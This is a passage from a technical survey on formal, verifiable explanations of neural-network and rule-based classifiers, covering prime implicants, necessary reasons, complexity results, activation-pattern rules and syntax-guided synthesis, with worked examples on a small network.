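| **Explanation {a, c}** | differ on a | differ on c |

Each list can be worked out from the other. The counterexamples are the minimal consistent ways of contradicting all the explanations. Here, "not a" contradicts both explanations. The other way is to combine "not b", which contradicts the first, with "not c", which contradicts the second. The same procedure turns the counterexamples back into explanations.

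This also links sufficient and necessary conditions. Each explanation is a sufficient condition for the class. The negation of each counterexample is a necessary condition, because no member of the class can satisfy the counterexample. In the example, joining the explanations with "or" gives "(a and b) or (a and c)", and joining the negated counterexamples, "a" and "b or c", with "and" gives "a and (b or c)". Both formulas describe the class exactly.

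A feature with more than two values can contradict an explanation in more than one way. In the decision list for dolphins, the explanations for "not a dolphin" are "gills" and "few teeth, length 4". Marques-Silva lists two counterexamples, "no gills, many teeth" and "no gills, length 3". There is also a third, "no gills, length 5", because length can be 3, 4 or 5.

A solver can find the explanations without a complete list of counterexamples. The algorithm by Ignatiev and colleagues proposes a smallest set of values that contradicts every counterexample found so far, and asks the solver whether it guarantees the class. On "a and (b or c)", a run could go as follows:

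1. The algorithm proposes the empty set. The solver returns the input (0, 0, 0), which is outside the class. Dropping unnecessary values leaves the counterexample {not b, not c}.
2. The next proposal is {b}. The solver returns (0, 1, 0), which shrinks to {not a}.
3. The smallest sets that contradict both counterexamples are {a, b} and {a, c}. Both guarantee the class, so they are explanations, and no others remain.

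Both main steps, querying the solver and finding a smallest set, are NP-hard. In the worst case, the algorithm also has to list exponentially many explanations and counterexamples.

The paper's experiment was small and used networks that distinguished black-and-white images of the digits 5 and 6. Because there were so many explanations, Ignatiev and colleagues let only the pixels in one patch of an image vary. For a 5 with a patch of 20 pixels, the algorithm found 20 explanations of one pixel each and a single counterexample, in which the whole patch is white. So the network predicts 5 exactly when at least one pixel in the patch is black. For a 6 with a patch of seven pixels, it found seven one-pixel explanations and a counterexample with the whole patch black. These results match the theorem, but each covers only variations of one image, so they are not evidence that the method works for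 a whole class.

### Global necessary reasons

A complete set of prime implicants may be too long to read, so another option is to look for the best single conjunction. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, do this for necessary conditions. All features in their setting are binary, and there are two classes. A condition is a conjunction of any number of comparisons of the form

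t = t′ or t ≠ t′,

where t and t′ can each be 0, 1 or a feature. For example, "v1 = 1 and v2 ≠ v3" requires the first feature to be present and the other two to differ. The empty conjunction, which every input satisfies, is also allowed.

A global necessary reason for class c is any condition in this language that is necessary for c, and so passes the coverage query. Calautti and colleagues suggest using such reasons to detect bias. For example, if being male is a necessary reason for getting a loan, the classifier never approves a woman. A necessary reason also shows how to avoid an unwanted class, since violating it always results in the other class.

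The empty condition is always necessary, so the useful reasons are those that admit as few inputs as possible. A reason is minimal if no other necessary reason in the language admits a smaller set of inputs. "Smaller" can mean either a strict subset or fewer inputs, and both criteria select the same reasons.

All minimal reasons for a class admit the same inputs, even if they look different. Suppose φ and ψ are both minimal but admit different inputs. Every member of the class satisfies both, so their conjunction, which the language also contains, is a necessary reason too. It admits only the inputs that both φ and ψ admit. Because φ and ψ admit different inputs, this shared set is strictly smaller than at least one of theirs, so φ and ψ cannot both be minimal.

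By the same argument, testing each comparison separately and joining all the necessary ones with "and" gives the minimal reason. For n features, there are n(n + 1) comparisons to test, excluding trivial ones and duplicates, so three features require 12 tests. For "a and (b or c)", only a = 1 holds for all three members of the class, so it is the minimal reason.

Sufficient conditions don't have a unique best conjunction. In the same language, "a and (b or c)" has three sufficient conditions that cannot be made more general: "a = 1 and b = 1", "a = 1 and c = 1", and "a = 1 and b ≠ c". Each covers two of the three class members and misses a different one. Joining two of them with "or" would cover the whole class, but the language has no general "or". The language does allow joining them with "and", but the result covers fewer members.

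### The cost of a weak language

The condition a = 1 admits four inputs, three of which belong to the class "a and (b or c)", so its separation is 75%. For "at least two of a, b and c", no comparison holds for all four members of the class. The minimal reason is the empty condition, which is true but tells us nothing about the class. The same happens with the admissions classifier. The table also includes the small network with inputs restricted to 0 and 4, treated as binary:

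| Class | Share of all inputs | Tightest necessary condition | Its separation | Best coverage by one sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and (b or c) | 37.5% | a = 1 | 75% | 67% |
| at least two of a, b, c | 50% | empty | 50% | 50% |
| admitted applicants | 37.5% | empty | 37.5% | 67% |
| c1, restricted inputs | 87.5% | empty | 87.5% | 57% |
| c2, restricted inputs | 12.5% | x1 low, x2 high, x3 low | 100% | 100% |

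The last two rows come from the same network. The language describes c2 exactly but cannot express a useful necessary condition for c1, because it allows a conjunction but not, in general, its negation.

Calautti and colleagues deliberately chose a weak language, arguing that conjunctions are easy to understand and that unrestricted "or" would allow exact formulas of exponential size. Comparisons between features already provide a limited form of "or", since v1 = v2 means both are 0 or both are 1.

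If each part of the conjunction could be an "or" of two feature values, such as "b or c", the tightest necessary condition would be exact for the first three classes in the table. For example, "at least two of three" would become "(a or b) and (a or c) and (b or c)". The proof that all minimal reasons admit the same inputs would still hold, and there would be only about twice as many parts to test. But the condition would still be empty for c1, which needs an "or" of three values. The geometric methods of 2023 to 2025 involve a similar choice when they enclose a class in a continuous domain, because the shapes they allow limit how tight the enclosure can be.

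### How hard the checks are

The difficulty of checking a necessary reason depends on the type of classifier. Calautti and colleagues compare four types: perceptrons (single neurons with a step activation), decision trees, binary decision diagrams (BDDs, which here don't need a fixed feature order), and multilayer perceptrons (ReLU networks with a step activation at the output).

| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | BDD | Multilayer perceptron |
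|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the condition necessary? | in L | in L | NL-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Is it a minimal necessary reason? | in L | in L | NL-complete | DP-complete |

L contains the problems that a computer can solve using working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input size. NL is the version of L in which the computer may guess. Every problem in L or NL has a polynomial-time algorithm. A problem is in co-NP if a "no" answer always has a short proof that is quick to check. DP contains problems that combine an NP question with a co-NP question. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class.

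For a perceptron, simple arithmetic shows whether a condition is necessary for a class. A perceptron that computes "a and (b or c)" outputs 1 when 2a + b + c ≥ 3. If a is 0, the sum is at most 2, even when b and c are both 1, so a = 1 is necessary for output 1. If b is 0, the sum can still reach 3, so b = 1 is not necessary. For a BDD, the test is whether any path reaches the class while violating the condition, which is a standard NL problem.

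Checking whether a condition is necessary for a class is in co-NP for multilayer perceptrons, because an input that belongs to the class but violates the condition is a counterexample, and running the network once confirms it. To prove that the problem is among the hardest in co-NP, Calautti and colleagues turn an arbitrary logic formula into a network that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. The impossible condition 0 = 1 is then necessary for class 1 only if the class is empty, meaning the formula has no solution.

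A minimal condition must be necessary, and every comparison that it doesn't already imply must fail for some member of the class. One such member per comparison is enough to prove the second part, so that part is in NP and the whole problem is in DP.

Finding a minimal reason for a network therefore takes at most n(n + 1) solver queries, each checking whether some member of the class violates one comparison. For a black-and-white image with 784 pixels, that is 615,440 queries. Any known member of the class rules out exactly half of the comparisons, so many of these queries can be skipped. Calautti and colleagues suggest using SAT solvers, which decide whether a Boolean formula has a solution and are often fast on problems that are hard in theory. Still, no method can find minimal reasons for all networks in polynomial time unless P = NP. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear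 how many features the approach can handle in practice.

These results don't apply to every use of the term "global necessary reason". *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) uses it for a single feature whose change alters the prediction for every input. No feature of "a and (b or c)" is necessary in that sense. For example, changing a makes no difference when b and c are both 0.

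### Finding short sufficient conditions

Calautti and colleagues leave sufficient conditions to future work, but Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) analyse them in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* for decision trees, rule-based classifiers and voting ensembles of these models. They consider both sets of feature values that guarantee a class and sets that rule it out, which are the two objects in the 2019 duality result.

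For a single decision tree, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a set of feature values that guarantees the class and from which no value can be removed. It follows one path to the class and drops each condition that isn't needed. Marques-Silva describes a tree for tic-tac-toe positions with a path that tests five features, three of them unnecessarily, because x3 = 1 and x5 = 1 already guarantee the class.

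Finding the smallest set is harder. Ordyniak and colleagues give an algorithm for trees that tries every set of up to k values, which takes about 2^k × n^k checks for n features. With 100 features, that is 8 million checks for k = 3 but about 10²³ for k = 10. They also prove that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to k. This is evidence that no algorithm can have a running time that is some function of k multiplied by a fixed power of the tree's size.

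Rule-based classifiers are harder to explain than decision trees, although people often regard both as easy to interpret. Decision sets are unordered if-then rules, and decision lists apply such rules in order. For both, even finding an explanation from which no value can be removed is co-NP-hard, including when every rule has only a few conditions. This is partly because it can be hard to tell whether a list of rules ever gives more than one answer.

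Voting makes trees hard to explain too. Five trees with ten leaves each can be merged into one tree with at most 100,000 leaves, and the fast algorithm then works on the merged tree. With 100 such trees, the merged tree can have up to 10¹⁰⁰ leaves. The problem is co-NP-hard if the number of trees is unlimited, even when each tree is very small, but it is manageable if both the number of trees and their size are small.

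These complexity results depend on unproven assumptions. The co-NP- and DP-completeness results of Calautti and colleagues and the NP- and co-NP-hardness results of Ordyniak and colleagues rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P ≠ NP. The W[1]-hardness results require the stronger assumption that some problems in W[1] have no algorithm that confines faster-than-polynomial growth in running time to a single parameter such as k.

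## Rules read from neuron activations, 2019 to 2025

The Boolean methods need features with only a few possible values. A ReLU network with continuous inputs has such features in its hidden layers, because each neuron there is either active or inactive for any given input. A formula over these states can describe part of a class without dividing the inputs into intervals.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, used this idea to find sufficient conditions automatically. Each of their rules requires some neurons to be on and others to be off, and ignores the rest. One of their two methods finds rules for a chosen layer in three steps:

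1. Run the network on a large set of inputs. For each one, record which neurons in the layer are on and which class the network predicts.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the class from the on/off statuses. A path through the tree becomes a candidate rule if all the recorded inputs that follow it belong to one class.
3. Ask a verifier to prove the candidates, starting with those that have the most support, meaning the most recorded inputs that satisfy them.

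If the verifier finds a counterexample, the method adds to the rule the other neurons in the same layer that have the same status for every recorded input satisfying the rule. This makes the rule stricter without reducing its support. If the proof fails again, the method copies the status of every neuron in the layer from a single input, tries the proof once more, and discards the rule if that proof also fails.

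### A rule for the small network

Suppose the recorded inputs for the small three-input network are these four:

| Input | h1 | h2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 3) | on | off | c1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | off | off | c1 |
| (2, 3, 0) | on | on | c1 |
| (0, 4, 3) | on | on | c2 |

A decision tree that tests h2 puts the first two inputs on the "off" branch. Both belong to c1, so "h2 is off" becomes a candidate rule for c1. The "on" branch contains both classes, and testing h1 doesn't separate them because h1 is on for both inputs on that branch.

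In terms of the inputs, this candidate is the condition x2 ≤ x1 + x3. It passed the separation query earlier, so it is sufficient for c1. The region fills 5/6 of the cube and c1 fills 41/45, so the candidate covers 75/82 of the class, or 91.5%.

The other 8.5% of c1 and all of c2 lie where h2 is on, and on/off statuses cannot separate the two there. The pattern "h1 off and h2 on" does guarantee c2, but it holds only along one edge of the cube, which has no volume.

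The second method of Gopinath and colleagues starts from one input instead of a tree. It takes the statuses of all the neurons for that input and drops neurons as long as the verifier can still prove the rule. Starting from (1, 1, 3), it drops h1 and gets "h2 is off" again. It cannot start from (0, 4, 3), because (2, 3, 0) has the same statuses but belongs to c1. In that case the method adds the condition that the output for c2 wins, which is 6x1 + 5x3 < 4x2 when both neurons are on. The resulting rule is correct and covers practically all of c2, but the added condition is the network's own arithmetic for that case, so the on/off statuses add little.

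### Input properties and layer properties

Gopinath and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. One kind, the input property, fixes the on/off state of every neuron it mentions and of every neuron that feeds into those, directly or through other layers. Each of these neurons' sums is then a linear function of the inputs, so each on/off condition is a linear inequality. Together, the inequalities define a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points.

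A layer property fixes neurons in one layer only. Earlier neurons can be on or off, and each possible combination of their statuses gives one convex piece, so the region is a union of convex pieces. For example, a network might have one input x between 0 and 4, first-layer neurons a = ReLU(1 − x) and b = ReLU(x − 3), and a second-layer neuron k = ReLU(a + b). The condition "k is on" holds only when x is below 1 or above 3. Also fixing whether a and b are on splits this condition into two input properties, one for each interval. In the small three-input network, "h2 is off" is both a layer property and an input property, because no hidden neuron feeds into h2.

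Layer properties usually apply to more inputs than input properties do. Gopinath and colleagues confirmed this in experiments on a network with ten layers of ten neurons that classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Half of their 22 input properties had a support of 19 images or fewer, and the largest support was 3,904. A layer property for the digit 6 involved only six neurons in the seventh layer and had a support of 5,145.

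Gopinath and colleagues recorded 384,221 inputs for one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. A rule for "clear of conflict" in the fifth of six hidden layers had a support of about 109,000. The verifier Reluplex could prove only a stricter version, which fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, and the paper gives no support figure for this version. The researchers also derived 3,600 input properties from inputs that satisfied the original rule, and Reluplex proved all of them in about a minute each.

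For a larger digit classifier, they only tested the rules. The aim was to make classification faster. If an image satisfied a rule at an early layer, the program returned the rule's class and skipped the remaining layers. Using rules that were at least 98% accurate on 5,000 validation images cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

### Prophecy

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that automates these steps and sends its rules to the Marabou verifier. The rules can also compare a neuron's value with a threshold, which helps when on/off statuses are too coarse. In the small network, "h1 ≤ 4 and h2 > 1" guarantees c2, because h1 − 4h2 is then negative. This rule covers 73% of c2, while the on/off rules covered none of it by volume. No single rule of this form is exact, because the class boundary, h1 = 4h2, is a sloping line in the plane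 of h1 and h2, and thresholds can only define rectangles.

The table shows four of the tool's rules, two for a small digit classifier and two for CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions. Each digit rule describes images of one digit that the network classifies correctly.

| Rule for | Support | Separation on test data | Coverage on test data | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| digit 5 | 4,332 | 100% | 78% | yes, within a box |
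| digit 2 | 917 | 95% | 18% | partial |
| CLIP right | 277 | 67% | 69% | none |
| CLIP wrong | 21 | 36% | 8% | none |

Marabou proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds, but only for inputs inside a box that Prophecy first draws around the training images that satisfy the rule. The box has one range for each pixel and one for each neuron in the layer. The rule also uses the last dense layer, which has ten neurons, one for each digit. It requires neuron 5 to exceed about 2,203 and puts upper limits on the others, so it comes close to restating that the score for 5 is the highest. The 2019 paper had already warned that layers too near the output give uninteresting rules.

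For the digit 2, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. After a timeout, Prophecy can narrow the check to the neuron values of one image, and finally to that image alone. The last check always succeeds because the network is already known to classify the image as required, so the significance of a proof depends on which stage produced it.

Gopinath and colleagues tested whether CLIP's activations could predict when it would confuse cars and trucks. They recorded 263,168 values per image from one layer and extracted the rules in 81 seconds. The figures for the two rules in the table don't support their view that the results are promising. The percentages imply a test set of 149 images, of which CLIP classified 100 correctly. The rule for correct predictions applied to 69 of those 100 and to 34 of the 49 errors, which is 69% in both cases, so it gave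 no information about whether CLIP was right. In a second attempt, they treated cars and trucks separately. The rules for correct predictions then reached a separation of about 59%, against a base rate of 34%, but the two rules for errors caught only 4 of the 49.

Earlier work has also used Prophecy's rules to repair networks, to detect inputs that contain a hidden trigger planted during training, and to measure how thoroughly a test set exercises a network. A monitor can also compare each new input with rules for correct and incorrect predictions and flag the doubtful ones. Good test results may be enough for most of these uses, since the rules only have to be usually right, but an explanation presented as a sufficient condition needs the proof.

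### One pattern for each class

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) look for a single rule per class, rather than the many that a decision tree produces. They call this rule a neural activation pattern. To find it, they run the network on all the training inputs of a class and keep the neurons that are active on nearly all of them or inactive on nearly all of them. An input follows the pattern if every neuron kept is in its usual state for the class.

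The threshold for "nearly all" is adjustable. If the method allows no exceptions, the pattern includes only neurons with the same status on every training input of the class. Allowing more exceptions adds neurons to the pattern, which makes it stricter, so fewer inputs follow it.

In the small network, h1 is on for practically all inputs in both classes. For inputs spread evenly over c1, h2 is off 91.5% of the time. If the method allows 5% exceptions, it leaves h2 out and the pattern for c1 is just "h1 on", which practically every c2 input also follows. If it allows 10%, the pattern becomes "h1 on and h2 off", which guarantees c1. The pattern for c2 is "h1 on and h2 on" at either setting. With 10% exceptions, no input can follow both patterns, but the c2 pattern is still not sufficient for c2, because 46.7% of the inputs that follow it belong to c1.

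The same trade-off appears in the results for MNIST. These are totals over all ten digits and 10,000 test images, based on the images' true labels:

| Exceptions allowed per neuron | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9,749 | 208 |
| 1% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 5% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 10% | 778 | 0 |

Allowing 1% exceptions per neuron loses about a fifth of the images, because an image must meet the conditions on hundreds of neurons at once and different neurons exclude different images.

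With no exceptions allowed, Geng and colleagues could construct, for any two digits, inputs that followed both patterns. With 1% exceptions, they proved that no two patterns overlap. At that setting, Marabou also proved that following the pattern for 1 is sufficient for any possible input to be classified as 1, and 84% of the test images of 1 follow it. The looser pattern, with no exceptions, covers 99% of those images, but with it Marabou could rule out only two of the other nine digits, even for inputs close to one particular image.

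The whole-space proof, the paper's strongest result, is for one digit. The other proofs, for four digits and for small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, cover only inputs that both follow the pattern and lie near a given image.

### Dropping unnecessary neurons

Many neurons in these patterns may not be needed for the proof. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, remove them one at a time and ask Marabou after each removal whether the proof still holds. If it doesn't, or if Marabou takes longer than five minutes, the neuron goes back in. Removing a neuron can only enlarge the region, so coverage can only rise. They tried this on a network that classifies breast tumours and on an MNIST network:

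| Class | Neurons before | Neurons after | Test coverage before | Test coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tumour class 0 | 102 | 31 | 81% | 95% |
| tumour class 1 | 93 | 32 | 80% | 94% |
| digit 0 | 751 | 480 | 72% | 99% |
| digit 1 | 745 | 491 | 70% | 99% |
| digit 4 | 712 | 506 | 75% | 97% |

These figures are remarkable if each final pattern is a sufficient condition for its class, but it is not clear that each one is. Geng and colleagues accept either a proof that every input following the pattern belongs to the class or a proof that every such input near a reference image does, and they don't specify which they used for each row. The starting coverage for digit 1 also differs between papers, at 70% here and 84% in the 2022 paper, although both describe the same type of network and allow the same 1% exceptions.

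The search needs one query per neuron, so it took 751 queries for digit 0. A faster version that removes random groups of neurons took 33 queries for the same digit and stopped with 532 neurons left, at a coverage of 93%.

Verification was infeasible for VGG-19, a large image classifier. Geng and colleagues instead estimated which neurons matter by generating images that fool the network and noting where their activations depart from the pattern. The resulting patterns rejected every fooling image in a test, but they covered only about 40% of the training images in their classes, and nobody has formally verified them.

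### Can a person read the rules?

A list of 480 neurons that must be on or off is a precise condition that a computer can check instantly, but a person can learn almost nothing from it about which images count as a 0. The 2022 paper calls its pattern for the digit 1 a candidate "machine-checkable definition", which seems fair. The 2024 paper leaves translating the patterns into human terms to future work.

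This objection does not apply to "h2 is off" because that condition translates into x2 ≤ x1 + x3. Any condition on a first-layer neuron also translates into one linear inequality. For a 784-pixel image, however, that inequality has up to 784 coefficients, and a condition on a deeper layer can translate into an enormous number of convex pieces.

Gopinath and colleagues offer two translations in the 2019 paper. One fits a box, with a range for each input, inside an input property. A box for ACAS Xu corresponds roughly to the rule that the advisory is "clear of conflict" if the distance is between 31,900 and 37,976, the other aircraft's bearing is between 1.68 and 2.51, its heading is −2.83, its speed is 300 and our own speed is between 414 and 507. People can read this, and experts on the system confirmed that such rules were valid and new to them. But the boxes cover little of the input space.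 This one has no volume, because it fixes two of the five inputs to single values. Of the 20 boxes in the paper's appendix, 18 fix at least one input, because the method doesn't let a box extend beyond the recorded inputs it came from.

The other translation takes one input that satisfies a rule and drops feature values as long as the remaining values still guarantee the rule. For one ACAS Xu input, a distance of 48,608 and two angles were enough, and neither aircraft's speed was needed. The result is short and comes with a guarantee, but, much like an abductive explanation, it explains one decision and no longer gives a rule for the class.

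*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu et al., 2025) presents NeuroLogic, the most direct attempt to answer the objection. NeuroLogic first picks neurons that are on for one class but not for the others. It then finds the neurons in the previous layer that contribute most to them, and gives each of these the threshold that best separates the class from the rest. Each threshold yields a true-or-false condition. NeuroLogic records which combinations of these conditions occur among the class's training inputs and joins the combinations with "or".

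The last step is to translate the conditions into familiar terms, such as petal length. This worked well on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, where one rule became "short petals mean the species setosa". Before translation, the rules made the same errors as the network. But the translation uses boxes that only approximately satisfy the original conditions, so the translated rules aren't proved statements about the network. They were also slightly less accurate than a decision tree built without using the network's internals (95.83% against 96.67%).

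The rules grow quickly on larger problems. For MNIST, the rule for each digit had an average of 1,636 alternatives of about 18 conditions each, or nearly 30,000 conditions in total. These rules classified 89.4% of test images correctly, compared with 97.6% for the network. When Geng and colleagues replaced the hidden conditions with visible templates of digit shapes, accuracy fell to 83.4%. For ResNet50, which classifies photographs into 1,000 categories, the rules averaged 236 alternatives per class and were 71.3% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the network. These figures measure accuracy against the correct answers, so they don't measure how often the rules agree with the network.

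People translated the ResNet50 rules into words by naming the parts of each photograph that triggered a condition. One rule became "nose and ears and legs mean English springer", a breed of dog. It is the most readable rule in any of these papers, and it held for all 892 images of the breed, but that coverage figure doesn't show how many other images satisfy it. The hidden conditions may well respond to something particular about springers, but the words don't capture it, since terriers also have noses, ears and legs.

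## Rules synthesised from examples and counterexamples, 2020 to 2025

Rules based on neuron activations are often hard to read because the network determines their form. In syntax-guided synthesis, the user chooses the form by supplying a grammar, which lists the building blocks of a formula and the ways to combine them. For example, a grammar might allow only comparisons between one feature and a constant, joined with "and". A program then searches the formulas the grammar allows for one that describes the class.

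The usual search method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which works as follows:

1. Start with a few inputs and the classes that the network gives them.
2. Find a formula in the grammar that is correct for all the examples collected so far. If there is none, report failure.
3. Check this formula against the network.
4. If the check produces a counterexample, add it to the examples and go back to step 2. Otherwise, return the formula.

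This splits a hard problem into two easier ones, because step 2 deals with only a finite list of examples and step 3 with only one formula at a time. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) treats the loop as one of a larger family of methods in which a learner repeatedly queries an "oracle", which here is whatever carries out step 3.

### Four rounds on the small network

Suppose we want a sufficient condition for c1 in the small three-input network, and the grammar contains only these half-planes over x1 and x3:

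- x1 ≥ t
- x3 ≥ t
- x1 + x3 ≥ t

The threshold t must be a multiple of 0.1 between 0 and 8. The starting examples are (1, 1, 3), which is in c1, and (0, 4, 0), which is in c2. A candidate must include every c1 example and exclude every c2 example. The synthesiser tries the three forms in the order above and takes the lowest threshold that fits. A solver then runs the separation query, looking for an input that satisfies the candidate but belongs to c2.

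| Round | Candidate | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 ≥ 0.1 | (1, 4, 0) |
| 2 | x3 ≥ 0.1 | (0, 4, 3) |
| 3 | x1 + x3 ≥ 3.1 | (0, 4, 3.1) |
| 4 | x1 + x3 ≥ 3.2 | none |

The counterexample in round 1 has the same x1 as the c1 example (1, 1, 3), so no condition on x1 alone can separate them. The next counterexample rules out conditions on x3 alone in the same way. That leaves the sum x1 + x3. It is 4 for the c1 example and at most 3 for the c2 examples, so the lowest threshold that fits is 3.1. One more counterexample raises the threshold to 3.2, and the solver proves that x1 + x3 ≥ 3.2 is sufficient. The formula covers 74.6% of c1 by volume.

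The c1 example steers the search towards a more general formula. Without it, the loop would stop at x1 ≥ 2.7, which is also sufficient but covers only 35.7% of c1.

The number of rounds depends on which counterexamples the solver returns. In round 2 it could have returned (0, 4, 0.1), which rules out only one threshold for x3, and the loop could have taken 30 rounds on x3 alone. If t could be any real number, the loop might approach 3.2 forever without reaching it. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* compares the power of different kinds of counterexample. For finite grammars, it relates the speed of the loop to the "teaching dimension", roughly the number of well-chosen examples needed to single out one candidate. Two examples are enough to single out 3.2 among the thresholds for x1 + x3: (0, 4, 3.1), which is in c2, and (0, 4, 3.2), which is in c1.

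An exact explanation must also pass the coverage query. The formula x1 + x3 ≥ 3.2 fails it because (0, 0, 0) is in c1 but does not satisfy the formula. Once this input is added as an example, the synthesiser reports failure, because the c2 example (0, 4, 0) has the same x1 and x3 and no formula over those two features can separate the two inputs. This failure proves that the grammar cannot express the exact rule.

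With a richer grammar that allows unequal coefficients, the loop could find 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 16, which is the most general sufficient condition that ignores x2 and covers 80.5% of c1. If the grammar also includes x2 and allows whole-number coefficients from −6 to 6, it contains the exact rule, 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0. However, the search is then much larger, with 2,197 combinations of coefficients instead of three.

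### Random tests in place of a solver

A solver needs the network's weights and may be unable to handle a large network. Neider and Ghosh (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, avoid both problems by treating the network as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Their tool, pacX, runs the same loop but checks each candidate on random inputs.

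The user picks a region of the input space, such as the surroundings of one input, and pacX looks for a formula that is exact or nearly exact within that region. Choosing the whole domain as the region gives a class-level explanation. The formulas are in quantifier-free first-order logic, which here means comparisons joined with "and", "or" and "not".

The user also sets two small numbers, ε and δ. If pacX finishes, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ its formula is wrong for less than a share ε of inputs. To achieve this, round i uses the following number of random inputs, rounded up:

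n = (i × ln 2 − ln δ) / ε

With ε and δ both at 0.05, that is 74 inputs in round 1, 88 in round 2 and 199 in round 10.

A formula that is wrong on at least a share ε of inputs passes n random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). With the n above, this limit is δ/2 in round 1, δ/4 in round 2, and so on. These limits add up to less than δ however many rounds the loop runs.

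For class c1 of the small network, with inputs drawn uniformly from the cube, the 74 tests of round 1 would treat three candidates like this:

| Candidate for c1 | Share of inputs where it is wrong | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| true | 8.9% | 0.1% |
| x2 ≤ x1 + x3 | 7.8% | 0.25% |
| 3(x1 + x3) ≥ 2x2 | 1.5% | 33% |

The last candidate is good enough for ε = 0.05, but it will probably fail the test because a single error is enough to reject it.

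The share ε depends on the distribution of the test inputs, and inputs outside the chosen region never count as errors. If few test inputs fall in the region, almost any formula can pass, so it makes sense to draw them from the region.

The loop may never end, but Neider and Ghosh give two conditions under which it ends. One is that the grammar contains finitely many formulas. Each counterexample permanently eliminates the current candidate, so eventually a candidate passes or none is left. If none is left, no formula in the grammar is exact, but the test may have rejected an acceptable approximate formula by chance, as it did the last candidate in the table.

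The other condition is that an exact formula exists and the synthesiser always returns the first fitting formula in some fixed order, such as shortest first. The search then moves forward through that order until it reaches the exact formula or an earlier one that passes.

pacX took 0.42 seconds to recover the rule "has fins and does not breathe" from a decision tree that recognises fish in a dataset of zoo animals. The results for neural networks were much weaker. Neider and Ghosh explained networks trained on three datasets, each time in the region around one input, with a limit of 300 seconds. The formulas were short, averaging six or seven comparisons, but their accuracy was only 69% for census records, 85% for iris flowers and 89% for zoo animals. Runs on all three datasets hit the time limit, so the probabilistic guarantee doesn't apply to these formulas.

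Finding candidates took nearly all the time, and testing them took at most 4%. The search was slow partly because the grammar required each candidate to be an "or" of conjunctions. Without this grammar, the synthesiser found candidates much faster, but they were far longer and, for the census and iris data, less accurate.

### Mimic programs

Bjørner, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Formal XAI via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, record the network's predictions on a fixed set of inputs and search for a "mimic program", a formula that reproduces every prediction. They search with cvc5, an SMT solver that can also synthesise formulas from a grammar. Tools like cvc5 usually run a counterexample loop internally, but here the counterexamples come from the recorded inputs, so the search doesn't query the network.

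The paper uses a different grammar for each type of data. For images, a program may only compare one pixel with another and branch on the result. Brightening the whole image uniformly doesn't change the program's answer, because the order of the pixel values stays the same. The columns of a table measure different things, so comparing them with each other makes little sense. Programs for tables instead compare each feature with a short list of constants, such as that feature's quartiles.

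More examples don't always make the program longer. In an illustration with tiny images of a 7 and a 1, the program "if pixel (4,2) is darker than pixel (4,3), then 7, else 1" fits two images but fails on a third. Adding a second comparison fixes this, but so does replacing the condition with a single comparison elsewhere in the image.

The main experiment used a network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Given 100 images as examples, cvc5 took 19 seconds on average and produced programs that compared an average of 13 pixels. Ordinary decision trees trained on the same images compared 51 pixels but took orders of magnitude less time to train. Programs built from 40 images agreed with the network on about 90% of other images, though this figure is rough because each of the ten runs tested only ten images.

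A second experiment used the Pima diabetes dataset, which has 768 patient records with eight features each. Most searches took less than a second, and the programs agreed with the network fairly well on new records, slightly better than decision trees did. But program size grew in proportion to the number of examples. If a short formula in the grammar described the network, the size should have levelled off once the search found it. The steady growth suggests that the programs were partly memorising individual records.

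Bjørner and colleagues say that a mimic program has no guarantee outside the supplied examples. For example, the previous section used four recorded inputs to the small network: (1, 1, 3), (0, 0, 0) and (2, 3, 0) in c1, and (0, 4, 3) in c2. The program "if x2 ≤ 3 then c1, else c2" reproduces all four predictions but agrees with the network on only 76% of the cube, compared with 91% for a program that always answers c1.

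### Diagrams that balance accuracy and simplicity

A mimic program must match every example, however long that makes it. Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, allow some errors and let the user choose between simpler and more accurate explanations. Their explanations are decision diagrams with a limited number of nodes, each applying one test from a fixed list. A diagram is Pareto-optimal if no other permitted diagram is better on either simplicity or accuracy without being worse on the other.

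To find such diagrams, they use weighted MaxSAT, a variant of the SAT problem with two types of clause. Hard clauses must be true. Each soft clause has a weight, and the solver maximises the total weight of the soft clauses that are true. The encoding has four parts:

- Hard clauses describe a valid diagram. Each node has exactly one test, and each outcome of the test leads to a class or to a node further down the list, which rules out cycles.
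- More hard clauses define one variable per sample, which is true exactly when the diagram gives that sample the same class as the black box.
- Each of these variables is also a soft clause with weight 1, so the solver gains one point for every sample that the diagram gets right.
- Other soft clauses reward unused nodes and tests that the user prefers.

The solution is one Pareto-optimal diagram. It may seem that changing the weights would produce all the others, but some never appear. Suppose the permitted tests for the small network are "x2 ≤ x1 + x3" and "x1 ≥ 1", and simplicity means using few tests. The best diagrams of each size are:

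| Tests used | Best diagram | Agreement with the network |
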